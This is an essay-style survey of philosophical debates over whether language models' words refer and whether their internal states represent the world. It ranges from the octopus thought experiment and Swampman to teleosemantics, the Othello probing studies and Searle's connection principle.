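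Donald Davidson also required more than a connection that runs through programmers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* summarises his view that meaning arises in a triangle of a speaker, an interpreter and a world that both can point to. When a child says "dog" and her father looks where she is looking, the dog they both react to helps settle what her word is about. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, Davidson objected that an interrogator who sees only typed words cannot observe how they connect with things, and so cannot find out what they mean.

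Davidson thought that a shared past matters too. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact duplicate of him. This "Swampman" would talk just as Davidson did, but Davidson held that it would mean nothing by its words, because it had never learned them from anyone or encountered the things they name. A language model trained on text has never looked at a dog with anyone either, but it differs from Swampman in that people who have looked at dogs wrote the text.

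### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that text alone is not enough. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning, as they define it, relates forms to something outside language. It consists of pairs

(*e*, *i*)

where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something that people can use *e* to get across. To understand an expression is to work back from *e* to *i*. A model that learns only from text gets many examples of *e* and none of *i*.

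In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A may well accept the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she means, and Bender and Koller say it would give itself away if she survived long enough to notice. GPT-2, a language model from 2019,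 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea.

This has failed as a prediction about what such systems could say, since chatbots now give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller also wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and a defender can always ask for a more sensitive one. But the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a model's training text contains plenty of advice about bears.

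Their claim that meaning cannot be learned from form does not depend on the prediction, because something might give good advice about bears without knowing what a bear is. The weak step in their argument is from "no examples of *i*" to "no way to learn about *i*". Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produces that movement. People's thoughts and intentions produce the text they write, so the text may carry evidence of them, and only experiments can show how much of that evidence a model extracts. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, reported in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

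Bender and Koller ask what the octopus can learn. A separate question is whether its words refer to anything. If it sends A the word "coconut", the word might refer to coconuts even if the octopus could not tell a coconut from a rope.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it refers to nothing unless the octopus has the right intentions. Their argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* has two premises.

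1. Words have a definite literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

It follows that the sentences a language model produces have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something caught in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She means the animal. The object is actually a cricket bat, as everyone else can see, so her hearers think she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge what Sita said to be false. If they are right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though everyone else had good reason to interpret it differently.

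They then extend the point to all words. A string of letters has no meaning in itself and could belong to many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, so something has to settle which one Sita is speaking. The intention can be very modest. Sita need not think about linguistic conventions, as long as she has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and one of them leads her to say "bat".

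They defend the second premise by pointing to how models work. The same kind of network can learn from text, images or protein structures, so they doubt that a language model registers that its data are linguistic, let alone what the words mean. They say that if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. That last step looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against.

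### Chains of reference

Many critics of the first premise appeal to externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on causal and social relations outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke gave the best-known account of how this works for names. Parents name a child, other people learn the name from them, and those people pass it on. A later speaker can refer to the person the parents named because her use of the name belongs to this chain, even if everything she believes about him is false.

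Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, although his only substantial information fits Gödel.

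Putnam made a similar point about substances. On an imaginary Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets believe the same things about what they call "water". But our word refers to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because each community has applied the word to the liquid around it.

Critics of language models say that the models receive only forms, which do not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have histories leading back to things such as Peano and water, and that these histories can determine what a model's words refer to whether or not the model has access to them. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write fluently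 about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. Izzy is human, though, and presumably has intentions. His case shows that someone cut off from the world can refer to things in it, but it does not show that reference is possible without intentions.

Kripke held that when you pick up a name from other people, you must intend to use it to refer to what they referred to. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you lack that intention, so you are no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have this kind of intention, which need not be conscious or explicit.

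Others try to do without the intention, and Millière and Buckner describe three such proposals. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because developers build the model to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that people can pass on a name involuntarily or by mechanical repetition. Emma Borg holds that a model's sentences get their standard meaning through deference to the linguistic community, although the model has no original intentionality.

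*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that Koch misdescribes training. It argues that a model treats people's posts only as data about sequences of words, just as someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books makes no use of what the books say. Part of its evidence is ChatGPT's descriptions of itself, which are weak support because they largely repeat published material. The essay still concludes that a model's sentences can be true or false, because the model's designers meant it to produce true ones. Its example is a bank's automatic message to "Samuel", which refers to a particular customer although nobody at the bank had him in mind.

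Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers. If a page from a biography blows into a faulty copier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, though nobody meant to copy it. But models also write new sentences, and copying words doesn't fully explain how those could have meaning. A program that picked single words at random might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but this would be an accident, like the ant's trail. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's sentences are not accidents of this kind, because the model produces intelligible text as a result of learning from intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish.

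### Words with more than one history

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but hold that intentions are still necessary. One history connects "bat" with flying mammals and another with sports equipment, so something must settle which history matters when a model prints the word. They say the model has only one vector for "bat", and only one for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. If the most common source of the name in the training text determined its reference, a chatbot that used the name when telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali.

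They are right only about a token's initial vector. Attention then revises that vector, so "bat" can have different vectors in a text about caves and a text about cricket. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about what the word means here. In their view, we give the word an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer and choosing the interpretation most likely to teach us something. But the question about mammals helped cause the word to appear, and an externalist can say that this connects the word with the animals.

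Some of their other examples are harder to answer, such as "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman may be wearing the glasses, and either may own them. If a model printed only these two sentences, there might be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses. But the sentences could still be about glasses, so this kind of example does not show that everything a model writes is meaningless.

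Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the comparison with photocopiers. They imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced texts with the same statistical properties as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. An externalist can accept the example without concluding that the outputs are meaningless, because the two models' words might differ in meaning as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth.

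### Names that nobody has used before

Chains of use cannot explain how a name refers if it first appears in a model's own output. Lederman and Mahowald describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and uses the names to describe it. Suppose the model draws a castle, calls one tower "Velnor" and writes that Velnor stands to the left of the gate. Nobody had used "Velnor" for that tower before, because the tower did not exist until the model drew it.

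They expected models to succeed at this task and asked what would follow if they did. They also gave GPT-4 the simpler task of choosing a historical figure and stating true facts about that person under an invented name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre.

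Perhaps some human being's intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people.

- **People who rate answers during training.** Models that have not had this training also produce apparently meaningful text.
- **Developers.** One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred.
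- **Users.** A random generator could have produced the same prompt, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **Readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but a reader can interpret marks left by the wind just as easily.

They suggest a simpler explanation, that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation would also help predict the model's answers to further questions about Starlight. For an interpretationist, such cases are evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise.

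Someone who rejects interpretationism can deny that the new names refer at all. Lederman and Mahowald admit that such a person could still accept that most of a model's text is meaningful, but would have to explain why names that seem to work well don't refer. Millière and Buckner report Pepp's suggestion that introducing a name may require only a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind, without beliefs or intentions about it. Her proposal requires less of the model, but it needs an account of how the model's inner states could single out an object.

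### Meaning from conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning depends on reference in the first place. "Justice" has no obvious referent and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, but both expressions are meaningful. We could also recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one that existed only online, because we know that people pay for stamps to have letters delivered. According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning comes from how the concept it expresses is related to other concepts. The equation

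*f* = *m* × *a*

does not exactly define force, mass or acceleration, but someone who grasps how it connects them understands something about what each term means.

Text contains much evidence about such relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which a model trained on text recovered important features of how colours relate to one another. In other research, a few examples were enough to align a model's internal structure with the world. Piantadosi and Hill say that the octopus lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, such as how coconuts look, but may have others, just as people had a concept of water before they knew that water is H₂O.

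Millière and Buckner raise the problem of holism. If all of a concept's relations contribute to its meaning, then changing one of them may change the meaning of every other concept in the network. Ann and her brother, who have different beliefs about stamps, might never mean quite the same thing by "stamp", "letter" or "post office". A defender can reply that only some relations matter, but must then explain which ones and why.

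Truth conditions, which specify how the world must be for a sentence to be true, are also hard to derive from relations between symbols. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make this objection even about "and", for which conceptual role semantics looks most plausible. The rules for "and" let us infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer either of them from "A and B". An electrical circuit that turns on a lamp only when two switches are on has the same structure but expresses nothing. The rules give "and" its meaning only if A and B already stand for claims that can be true or false.

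Putnam's Twin Earth raises the same problem for nouns, because "water" may be related to "rain" and "thirst" in the same way on both planets even though it refers to a different liquid on each. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. Someone who thinks machine language is meaningful could combine this view with externalism. A model would then learn from text how "water" is related to other words, and the word's history would determine which liquid it refers to.

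### Linguistic and mental intentionality

The argument from missing intentions makes a sentence's meaning depend on the mind of whoever produces it. But each of us learns a language that other people have already made meaningful, so using a word with its existing meaning may require less than having a thought of one's own about the thing it names. Two theories of language, neither devised for machines, suggest how a model could use words this way.

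Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Aristotle's friends were producers, because they could recognise him and add new information about him. Everyone who uses his name today is a consumer, relying on information that others have passed on. Some philosophers classify language models as consumers too, because the models have stored much of the information associated with names but have had no contact with the people named. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, so anyone who applies his theory to models has to drop that condition or replace it.

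Ruth Millikan's theory depends even less on the speaker's mind. It explains a word's meaning by why people keep reproducing the word. "Rain" survives because speakers and hearers both benefit when it communicates something about rain, and later uses inherit this function whatever an individual speaker has in mind. Unlike the ant's marks, a model's words arguably belong to this line of descent. A model prints a word because it is probable, but the word is probable in that place partly because it is useful to people. A model's words might satisfy Millikan's account of language even if, on her related theory of inner representation, its inner states were not about anything.

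Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that maps, diagrams and inscriptions have content although they have no minds. Lederman and Mahowald use the example of a photocopier to argue that a device can produce meaningful sentences without understanding them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopier can do this. They say a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the machine preserves the meaning that Carson's intentions gave the text, but that a language model does not preserve meaning in this way.

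## Whether a machine's inner states can represent the world

A photocopied page is meaningful because people read and write English. Nobody reads or writes the patterns of activity in Ann's brain or in a network, so if those patterns are about anything, it must be because of something other than linguistic convention. Many philosophers have looked for an explanation in facts that the natural sciences could recognise, such as causes and biological functions. They try to explain what makes a state represent rain without using words like "means" or "believes". If they succeed, researchers could check whether a machine's states meet the same conditions.

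### Information and error

Fred Dretske started from information. Smoke carries information about fire, and a tree's rings carry information about its age, whether or not anyone notices. In his definition from 1981, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*) = 1

and the probability would be lower without the signal.

Representation must involve more than this, because a representation can be wrong. If the probability is 1, the signal never occurs unless *s* is *F*. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would let one signal in twenty occur when *s* is not *F*, but would give no reason to call those signals mistakes.

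The usual example is a frog. Cells in its eye respond to small dark moving objects, and the frog snaps at whatever set them off. In a pond this is normally a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet rolled past it. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents flies-or-pellets, and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the same problem for an artificial network. Suppose that pictures of dogs cause a certain activation, and so does a badly lit picture of a horse. The causes alone do not settle whether the activation represents dogs and misrepresented the horse, or represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and was accurate.

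### What a state is supposed to do

To count the frog's response to the pellet as a mistake, we need to say what the frog's state is supposed to respond to. Biologists already talk about what organs are supposed to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the most widely held account, pumping is the function because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, which is why hearts still exist. A heart that doesn't pump is defective, even if it still thumps.

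Ruth Millikan used this idea to explain content. The frog's ancestors survived partly because, when this state made them snap, they often caught food. The state therefore has the function of guiding the frog to food, and it misrepresents when the object is a pellet. It need not be right most of the time. An animal that bolts at every rustle may be wrong nine times out of ten, but it has this alarm because bolting saved its ancestors when the rustle was a predator.

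Dretske came to a similar view and gave learning a central role. If a rat gets food for pressing a lever when a tone sounds, an inner state that carries information about the tone comes to control the pressing *because* it carries that information. The role of learning matters for machines because neural networks learn but do not reproduce.

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which such theories have converged. A state must carry information about a feature, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. The history of selection or learning connects the two conditions, because it can favour a state only through the state's effects. Information that affects nothing therefore cannot give a state a function.

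Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection is too coarse to determine what a state represents. If every fly in the pond was a small dark moving thing, then catching flies and catching small dark moving things helped the frog's ancestors equally. Millikan says the state represents food. Karen Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving, which would mean the frog represents the pellet correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that such worries are misguided if theories of content are meant as scientific explanations rather than attempts to settle a metaphysical question. That may be fair about frogs, but a similar ambiguity arises with language models, where the dispute is whether a state tracks rain or only the way people write about it.

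Fodor's own theory, which does not appeal to history, holds that a state represents the cause on which its other causes depend, provided that this cause does not depend on them. If dogs stopped causing the "dog" activation, horses in bad light would stop causing it too, but dogs would still cause it if horses stopped. The activation therefore represents dogs even when a horse causes it, which allows for error. Critics suspect that the dependence is one-sided because the state already means "dog".

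### Swampman and the accidental network

Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of him that lightning creates in a swamp, is a test case for theories that explain representation by history. When it rains, Swampman puts up an umbrella just as Davidson would, but neither evolution nor learning gave him the inner state that makes him do so. On Millikan's theory, that state therefore has no function and does not represent rain. Many people find this hard to believe. A defender can answer that the theory aims to explain actual creatures, all of which have histories, and that intuitions about an impossible coincidence should not count for much.

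Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the test to two language models. Developers train the first in the normal way, while the second gets exactly the same weights by chance before any training. They hold that the first model's states can represent the world and the second's cannot, because nothing in the second model's past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. But even a little training would begin to give the second model the functions it lacks. They take this point from Nicholas Shea. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends Shea's theory as a response to Swampman because it ties representation less closely to evolution.

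Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both models. If history matters in this way, examining a network on its own, however thoroughly, cannot show that its states have content. Fodor's theory avoids this consequence because the dependencies it appeals to hold in the present.

### From the dictionary to the vector

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how a computer's symbols could have a meaning that does not depend on the people who interpret them. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a string of characters, finds only more characters to look up, and never gets off what Harnad called the merry-go-round. A computer that relates symbols only to other symbols seems to be in the same position.

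Harnad's solution is a detailed version of the robot reply to Searle. A system should connect its basic symbols to sensory images and to detectors for the features that distinguish categories. It can then build further symbols from these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". In *Vector Grounding* (2023), Harnad says that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to learn the rest of a dictionary through definitions. "Apple" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle apples. A language model trained only on text has no directly grounded words, so he thinks its output has meaning only for us.

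Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, so the vectors are not arbitrary in the way that the shape of a symbol is. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this alone does not help, because a model might relate vectors only to other vectors. They call this the vector grounding problem, and distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

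- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing it represents, as a map of Paris is connected to Paris.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word's representation to representations of sights, sounds or movements.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to the representations of other words.
- **Communicative grounding** is what speakers do when they make sure they understand each other.
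- **Epistemic grounding** connects an expression to stored information, such as a database.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because linking the word "football" to an image of a football just raises the question of what makes the image about footballs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but denies that they have solved the problem.

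Harnad can object that this misreads him, since the ability to pick up an apple is a relation to apples, not to another representation. He is right, but his proposal still needs a standard of error. If a robot picks up a wax apple, we can call this a mistake only if something makes its state about apples rather than about round red things, and the same problem arose with the frog.

### Training as selection

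Coelho Mollo and Millière think the information condition is easy to meet. The people who wrote the training text had seen rain and coconuts, and their experience affected what they wrote, so a state that varies with the text can carry information about the weather. Similarly, most people have learned about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

Function is harder to establish. Millière and Buckner credit Patrick Butlin with the worry that predicting the next token is the wrong kind of task to give a state the function of tracking the world. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the text. If a web page says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model scores worse for predicting "Canberra" instead of "Sydney".

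Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that developers also train chatbots on people's preferences between answers. Their argument from this training has four steps.

1. Raters prefer accurate answers, so the score of an answer depends partly on how the world is.
2. Training favours the inner states that help to produce answers with high scores.
3. Some of these states help because they carry information about the world.
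4. So those states have the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent when they fail to.

In a 2024 article, the philosopher J. Grindrod found it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model has intentionality, when models are already impressive without the procedure. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since on their view the frog's state has content but does nothing impressive.

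Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, thinks preference training mainly controls the model's output and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged. Coelho Mollo and Millière need not claim that this training creates new states, since selection can preserve an organ as well as build one. But their argument does require that a state survived the training because it contributed to accurate answers, not merely because nothing disturbed it, and only research on particular states could show that.

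*Do LLMs Really Represent the World* raises a harder objection. It accepts the function-based theory but draws a different conclusion from it. Raters reward what they *believe* to be accurate. If they all think the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour that answer. On this view, training on text gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and the later training redirects those states toward human beliefs rather than the world. The paper adds that a system could understand things without representing the world in this sense.

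One can reply that careful raters' beliefs usually follow the facts, but the states could then be tracking either the facts or the beliefs, the same ambiguity as with flies and small dark things. The argument works better where nobody's opinion determines the score, as when developers train models on programming tasks that a computer marks by running the code. A program that crashes gets no credit, even if it looked right to someone.

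### Cameras and bodies

If what a model's states represent depends on its training history, adding a camera or a body may make no difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewards only correct matching, so they doubt that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond the pictures and captions. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps for a robot to carry out. The language model got no further training on whether the robot succeeded, so on their account its states represent no more than they did before.

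They conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. The claim that they are unnecessary depends on the argument that preference training can supply the function without them. The claim that they are insufficient needs only the point that a robot's movements cannot give a function to states that were fixed beforehand and never change in response to what happens.

Training that depends on physical success is different. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out recent models that learn from images, instructions and robot movements together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Some of such a model's states persist because they help the robot succeed. If training kept a state because it guides a gripper to a cup, that state is, in a fairly clear sense, wrong when the cup is somewhere else. Harnad and his critics could agree about this case, though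 for different reasons.

### Maps and mirrors

A street map represents a city partly because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places. Some philosophers think inner states can represent things in the world through a similar structural correspondence, in which relations among the states mirror relations among those things.

Researchers have found many such correspondences in language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 a few colour words with the numbers that computers use for them, such as [255; 0; 0] for red. The model then gave good estimates of the numbers for other colour words. Patel and Pavlick also drew simple grids in text and labelled a few positions with words like "left" or "north". GPT-3 could extend the labels to new grids even when all the directions had been rotated, so it was not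 just repeating the usual associations of the words.

A correspondence alone is not enough for representation, because correspondences are too easy to find. For example, we can pair three cities, one north of another, with any three coins, and define a relation that holds between two coins whenever the first coin's city is north of the second's. The coins then mirror the cities, although the coins have nothing to do with them. Researchers who study neural networks limit this freedom by choosing a relation in advance, such as the distance between vectors, but a network with thousands of dimensions still offers many relations.

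The usual remedy is to require that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success depends on the correspondence holding. In *Can structural correspondences ground real‑world representational content in large language models*, Williams (2025) examines what this would require. A basic language model learns from text, takes in text and puts out text. If its only task is to continue a text, its success seems to depend on how well its states match patterns in writing, whether or not they also match the world. Williams still considers it a live empirical possibility that such models represent the world through structural correspondences. The objection is therefore to inferring representation from a correspondence alone, and further evidence could still support the claim that a model represents the world.

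### The network that plays Othello

It is hard to find out what a chatbot's states track, because nobody can list everything its training text describes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) therefore studied a much smaller world, the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs of their own colour on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

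The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, so at first it had no information that C4 was next to C5. They trained one version on part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves generated by a computer.

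On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without the games that began with it. That version still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

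They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activity. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The lowest error rates across the layers were as follows.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
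| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The probe did not do well on the untrained network. This suggests that its success on the trained network did not come from computing the board position itself from traces of the moves in the activity, since a probe powerful enough to do that should have done well on both networks.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by changing it. Suppose it is black's turn, with a black disc on C3, a white disc on D3 and E3 empty. Black may play E3, because that traps the white disc. The researchers altered the network's activity until the probe classified D3 as black. If the network uses the information, it should then stop predicting E3, unless that move traps a disc in another direction. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original state.

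They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrongly predicted or missing move as an error. Measured against the altered board, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors and the new ones 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could hardly have memorised what to do in these positions, since they never occur in a legal game.

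A follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), explained why the linear probes had done badly. The probes had been trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, but the network classifies discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes trained on that distinction worked well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy, and that the learned features were very similar across models.

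### Local rules and larger models

Millière and Buckner define a "world model" modestly, as a representation that preserves the structure of a system's surroundings and affects what the system does. The Othello network, which is often said to have a world model, seems to meet this definition. But they also report later research suggesting that the network has no single procedure for working out the board. It appears to rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. One rule might cover only what happens to a few neighbouring squares after a move on a particular edge. There is also no evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to simulate future moves, as a person planning ahead would.

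This shows that a successful probe can make a network's knowledge look more unified than it is. The network may still represent the board, since people also get around a town by a patchwork of landmarks and habits. The network trained on taxi routes, whose implicit map contained impossible streets, is a similar case.

General-purpose language models can also pick up the layout of a small world from their prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which fruits are linked in a network and a model receives, as text, a random walk from one fruit to the next. A linear probe can then recover the network's layout from the model's activity, but models need a few worked examples before they use what they have encoded. A model can therefore encode information without using it, and a probe alone would not have revealed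 this. The paper also notes that its worlds are static, so the results do not show whether models represent how things change or what causes what.

### The board and the moves

Together, a probe and an intervention can show that a state carries information about a feature and that the network uses that information, but not that the state is *supposed* to match the feature. After Li and colleagues altered the network's activity, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board and sometimes illegal in the actual game. Someone who regards the state as just a link in a chain of causes can accept these results and still deny that anything in the network was wrong, though it is natural to say that the intervention made the network misrepresent the position.

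A function-based theory can answer that training kept this state because tracking the board improved predictions of the next move. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that in this case training on prediction alone may be enough for a state to represent the world, though they offer this more cautiously than their argument from preference training.

The Othello case is unusually favourable, however, because the moves so far completely determine the position:

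board = *f*(move₁, move₂, …, move*ₜ*)

Because the moves determine the board, a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the sequence of moves. The 20 million random games were never played on a physical board. Butlin's worry can return here, since one may say that the network represents only something about its input. By contrast, no text determines whether it is raining in Bristol now, so a state could match everything a model has read and still be wrong about the rain. This example makes the difference between tracking text and tracking the world clearer, but it also makes it harder to show that training selected for tracking the world.

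Even if some of a model's states represent the world, they need not represent it in our terms. Researchers looked for the colours of discs in the Othello network, but it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a language model's states might be partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its conditions of success differ so much from ours. A probe trained to find a human concept could then succeed by detecting something that only overlaps with that concept.

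They do not claim that such states amount to understanding. On their view, neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them. One reader of their post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their inner states guide them to success, and asked what the difference is. On a function-based theory there may be no difference in kind, and a well-tuned heating controller may have a state that is about a room's temperature. Those who find that absurd usually think aboutness requires something that no history of selection can provide, and many of them think it is consciousness.

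## Consciousness as a source of intentionality

For much of the late twentieth century, analytic philosophers treated aboutness and experience as separate topics. On this view, a belief is about something but there is nothing it is like to have it, while an itch feels like something but isn't about anything. Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) call this view "separatism". They reject it, as Searle and a few others had already done, and argue that the basic kind of aboutness comes from experience. If they are right, evidence about a machine's behaviour, training or inner workings cannot show that its states have this kind of aboutness unless it also shows that the machine has experiences.

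### Searle's connection principle

Ann believes that the evening star is bright. The evening star and the morning star are both the planet Venus, but Ann doesn't know this and has no opinion about the morning star. Her belief presents Venus as the evening star, not as the morning star. Searle calls the way a state presents its object its "aspectual shape". *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (Searle, 1990) uses this idea to defend the connection principle, that every unconscious intentional state must in principle be accessible to consciousness.

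Ann still has her belief while she is busy with her tax return. What makes it a belief about the evening star and not the morning star at that moment? *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?* (Kriegel, 2003) reconstructs Searle's answer in detail. A shortened version follows.

1. Some unconscious states are literally about things.
2. Whatever is about something presents it under an aspect.
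3. The only facts about an unconscious state are facts about neurons, and these do not fix an aspect.
4. The only other thing that could fix the aspect is how the state would present its object if it were conscious.
5. So every unconscious state that is about something could be conscious.

Searle supports the first step by arguing that unconscious states explain what people do, and that only states with real content could do so. Kriegel describes a fish that flees from a whale. Its brain state may carry the information that a whale is coming, or equally that a collection of attached whale parts is. Either way the information explains the flight, so a state can explain behaviour without presenting anything under one definite aspect. But if the same were true of Ann's unconscious beliefs, only conscious states would have aboutness, which would make aboutness depend on consciousness even more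 than Searle claims.

The second step is close to Chisholm's point that when we report a belief, we cannot always swap one name for another name of the same thing. Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle's notion of an aspect already includes consciousness. If an aspect is how a thing appears to someone, neurons alone may well not determine it, but then it is unclear whether unconscious states have aspects at all.

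Kriegel considers the third step the most contentious. On naturalistic theories, content depends on how neurons are related to their surroundings as well as on the neurons themselves. Suppose Ann's state formed when she looked at the evening sky, and it sends her to the west window at dusk but never to the east window at dawn. Those facts seem to connect it with the evening star. Searle borrows a harder case from Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, so a brain has the same causal relations to both.

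Kriegel answers with a dilemma about what makes Ann's *conscious* thought a thought about rabbits. If it is a natural relation between her brain and rabbits, an unconscious state could stand in that relation too. If it is not natural, Searle's argument requires us to give up trying to explain the mind naturalistically.

*Searle's unconscious mind* (2000) raises a different problem for the fourth step by arguing that if an unconscious state's aspect is only a power to cause conscious states, the state itself lacks the aspect it would need to explain behaviour. For example, Ann may walk to the west window while thinking only about her taxes. The thought she would have about the evening star if she stopped to think does not seem to be what moves her. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, likewise objects that potential consciousness does not preserve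 an aspect in the way actual consciousness does.

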